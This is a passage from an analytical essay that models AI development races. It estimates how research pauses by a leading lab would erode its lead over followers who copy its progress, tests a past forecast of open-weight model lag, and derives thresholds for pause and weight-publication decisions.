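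The AI Futures Project's simulation gives a median delay of two to three days, which is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. Pretraining is only one part of a laboratory's work, and the rest continues.

Other restrictions of similar length cause much longer delays. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research. If that wait started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, then in the same simulation the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. The effect grows because the wait applies to each new model. Even a 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay the white-collar milestone by about four weeks.

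These are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, and different assumptions about how much AI speeds up research would change them. But the difference between a few days and several months is large enough to matter in a race model. The model should represent a pause as a reduction in the leader's speed, and the size of the reduction depends on which activities stop.

### If the leader stops completely

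A complete stop is the simplest case to calculate, and it shows how much the unknown diffusion rate matters. Suppose the leader is eight points ahead and stops all research. The follower continues its own research at *b* points a year and copies whatever it has not yet copied. By the gap equation, it draws level after

ln(1 + φ*g*/*b*) ÷ φ years,

where *g* is the gap at the start. If φ is zero, the time is simply *g*/*b*. The table applies this to the three cases that all produce the same steady eight-point gap and the same backward lag of 6.4 months.

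| Case | Share of progress copied | Follower draws level after | Leader's position after 6 months | Leader's position after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 9.1 months | 2.1 points ahead | 0.7 points ahead |
| B | 13% | 6.9 months | 0.9 points ahead | 1.2 points behind |
| C | 0% | 6.4 months | 0.5 points ahead | 2.0 points behind |

In every case the follower starts at 15 points a year. It keeps that speed in case C, but in case A it slows to seven points a year by the time it catches up, because there is nothing left to copy. The follower that depends most on imitation therefore takes longest to catch a leader that has stopped, even though imitation kept it close before.

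After a six-month pause, the leader is still ahead in all three cases. In case C it is ahead by only 12 days, and no benchmark can measure a lead that precisely. After an eight-month pause, the leader is still ahead only in case A. Since past scores look identical in all three cases, the leader can't use them to determine whether it would still be ahead after eight months.

If the leader resumes its old speed after the six-month pause, its lead grows back to 5.8 points within a year in case A and to 2.5 in case B. In case C it stays at half a point, so the pause permanently reduces the lead.

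All of this assumes that everyone the follower copies has stopped. If one American company pauses and the others continue, a Chinese follower still has new models to copy. It keeps improving by 15 points a year and reaches the paused company's level after 6.4 months, even in case A. A company can't count on the extra time in case A unless the others pause too.

### Adding the uncertainty in the lag

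The lag itself is uncertain too. Recent estimates for open-weight and Chinese models range from about three months on the Progress Index to ten on private benchmarks. If the gap has been steady, the forward lag has a simple relation to the backward lag:

forward lag = backward lag × (−ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*),

where *s* is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. In case A the multiplier is 1.43, and in case B it is 1.07. In Gan's example, with a share of 81 percent, it is about 2.05, which turns a six-month lag into the 12 months that Gan used.

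| Measured lag | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 months | 3.2 months | 3.0 months |
| 6.4 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 months | 14.3 months | 10.7 months | 10.0 months |

The time until the follower catches up ranges from 3 months to more than 14. The six-month and eight-month plans both fail in every case if the measured lag is three months, and both pass in every case if it is ten months. The choice of benchmark therefore matters more here than the difference between cases A and C, and measuring the lag better could settle some decisions without new evidence on imitation.

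### A forecast that reached its date

A modeller might try to narrow the range by extending the recent trend. Dborin's line, fitted in June 2026, is a rare chance to test that approach because it put the date when open-weight models would catch up at exactly 3 December 2026.

Dborin's average lag across 18 benchmarks stayed at just under five months because a large fall in the coding lag offset moderate growth in the lags on most other tests. The coding lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two, so it could not keep falling at that rate for much longer.

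On 3 December the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days, so the line was wrong by about three months and the flat average by a little under two. But on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days, which is closer to the line's forecast of zero than to the flat average's forecast of five months. Which forecast is more accurate therefore depends on where the test day falls between releases.

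Zhang and colleagues found that Artificial Analysis rescaled the Intelligence Index in July and again in October, so an exact test would require running the newest models on the June version, which Dborin used. Across such changes, a typical model's new score was between 56 and 88 percent of its old one. Cutting every score by the same proportion wouldn't alter a lag in months, but new tests in the index can change which model ranks first.

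The gap equation also gave a theoretical reason to distrust the line. In it, imitation brings a follower closer to the leader but never past it, and as long as the leader's own research is faster, the gap settles above zero. Extending the line past zero means assuming that the follower's own research has become at least as fast as the leader's, which can't be inferred from past lags. The forecast by scaling01 that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index during 2027 depends on the same assumption.

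### Setting the inputs

A modeller can still get useful answers by using ranges for these estimates. For a race between the United States and China, a reasonable range is 3 to 10 months for the measured lag and 10 to 80 percent for the share of progress that comes from copying. The multiplier then ranges from 1.05 to 2.01, which gives a forward lag of about 3 to 20 months.

When the gap is steady, φ is tied to the lag and the copied share, so a modeller who changes the lag must also change φ or the copied share. Suppose the lag in case A rises from 6.4 months to 10. If the copied share stays at 53 percent, the follower needs 14.3 months to catch up. If φ stays at 1 instead, the copied share rises to 83 percent and the catch-up time to 21.5 months. Either choice is defensible, but the modeller should make it deliberately. The same applies to modelling chip controls, which lower the follower's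 research speed and may also change how much it copies.

People who use ranges are also tempted to report how often a plan succeeds, which depends on the ranges they choose. If every lag from 3 to 10 months and every copied share from 10 to 80 percent is equally likely, the six-month pause succeeds in 79 percent of simulated runs. If the lags stop at seven months, it succeeds in 63 percent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* found the same problem when comparing release policies. Keeping a model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7 percent of runs with narrow input ranges, 18.3 percent with medium ones and 32.3 percent with wide ones. The study says that these shares are not probabilities.

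The right estimate depends on the race being modeled. For a pause by a single American company, the relevant lead is over its American rivals. When the lead has changed hands among these companies, they have usually been three points or less apart, which amounts to at most about two and a half months of progress. The six-month starting value suits the American lead over China and the date when outsiders can download a comparable model, but the time until an attacker or defender uses that model effectively needs a separate estimate. Theft could also spoil a pause, whatever the measured lag. If the chance of theft were 20 percent a year, for example, it would happen during about one six-month pause in ten.

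Starting from a decision and finding the values at which it changes is often useful. Across the whole range of copied shares, a joint six-month pause succeeds if the measured lag is more than 5.7 months and fails if it is less than 3.0. For an eight-month pause, the limits are 7.6 and 4.0. If the lag is six months, the central estimate, it is just long enough for the six-month pause to succeed at any copied share in the range, but the eight-month pause succeeds only if the follower copies more than about 45 percent of its progress. Evidence on whether that share is 30 or 60 percent would therefore affect the decision about an eight-month pause, but evidence on whether it is 50 or 70 percent would not.

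The same search can show which measurement would be most useful. If the true lead, counting developers' unreleased models, is six and a half months, the eight-month pause passes only if the copied share is above 35 percent. If the lead is nine months, the pause passes at any share. An American government considering such a pause might therefore learn more from asking its own companies when they finished their best models than from years of research on imitation.

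*Who Does Withholding Delay?* derives a threshold of this kind for publishing a model's weights. Let *k* be the net cost of publishing if capable attackers could never find a substitute, as a share of the harm those attackers could do with the model. At the study's discount rate of 35 percent a year, publishing is better than restricting if attackers would find a substitute within

(1 − *k*) ÷ (0.35*k*) years

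on average. If *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 34 months, and it hardly matters whether attackers need four months or seven. If *k* is 0.85, the threshold is six months, and the same three-month difference decides the policy.
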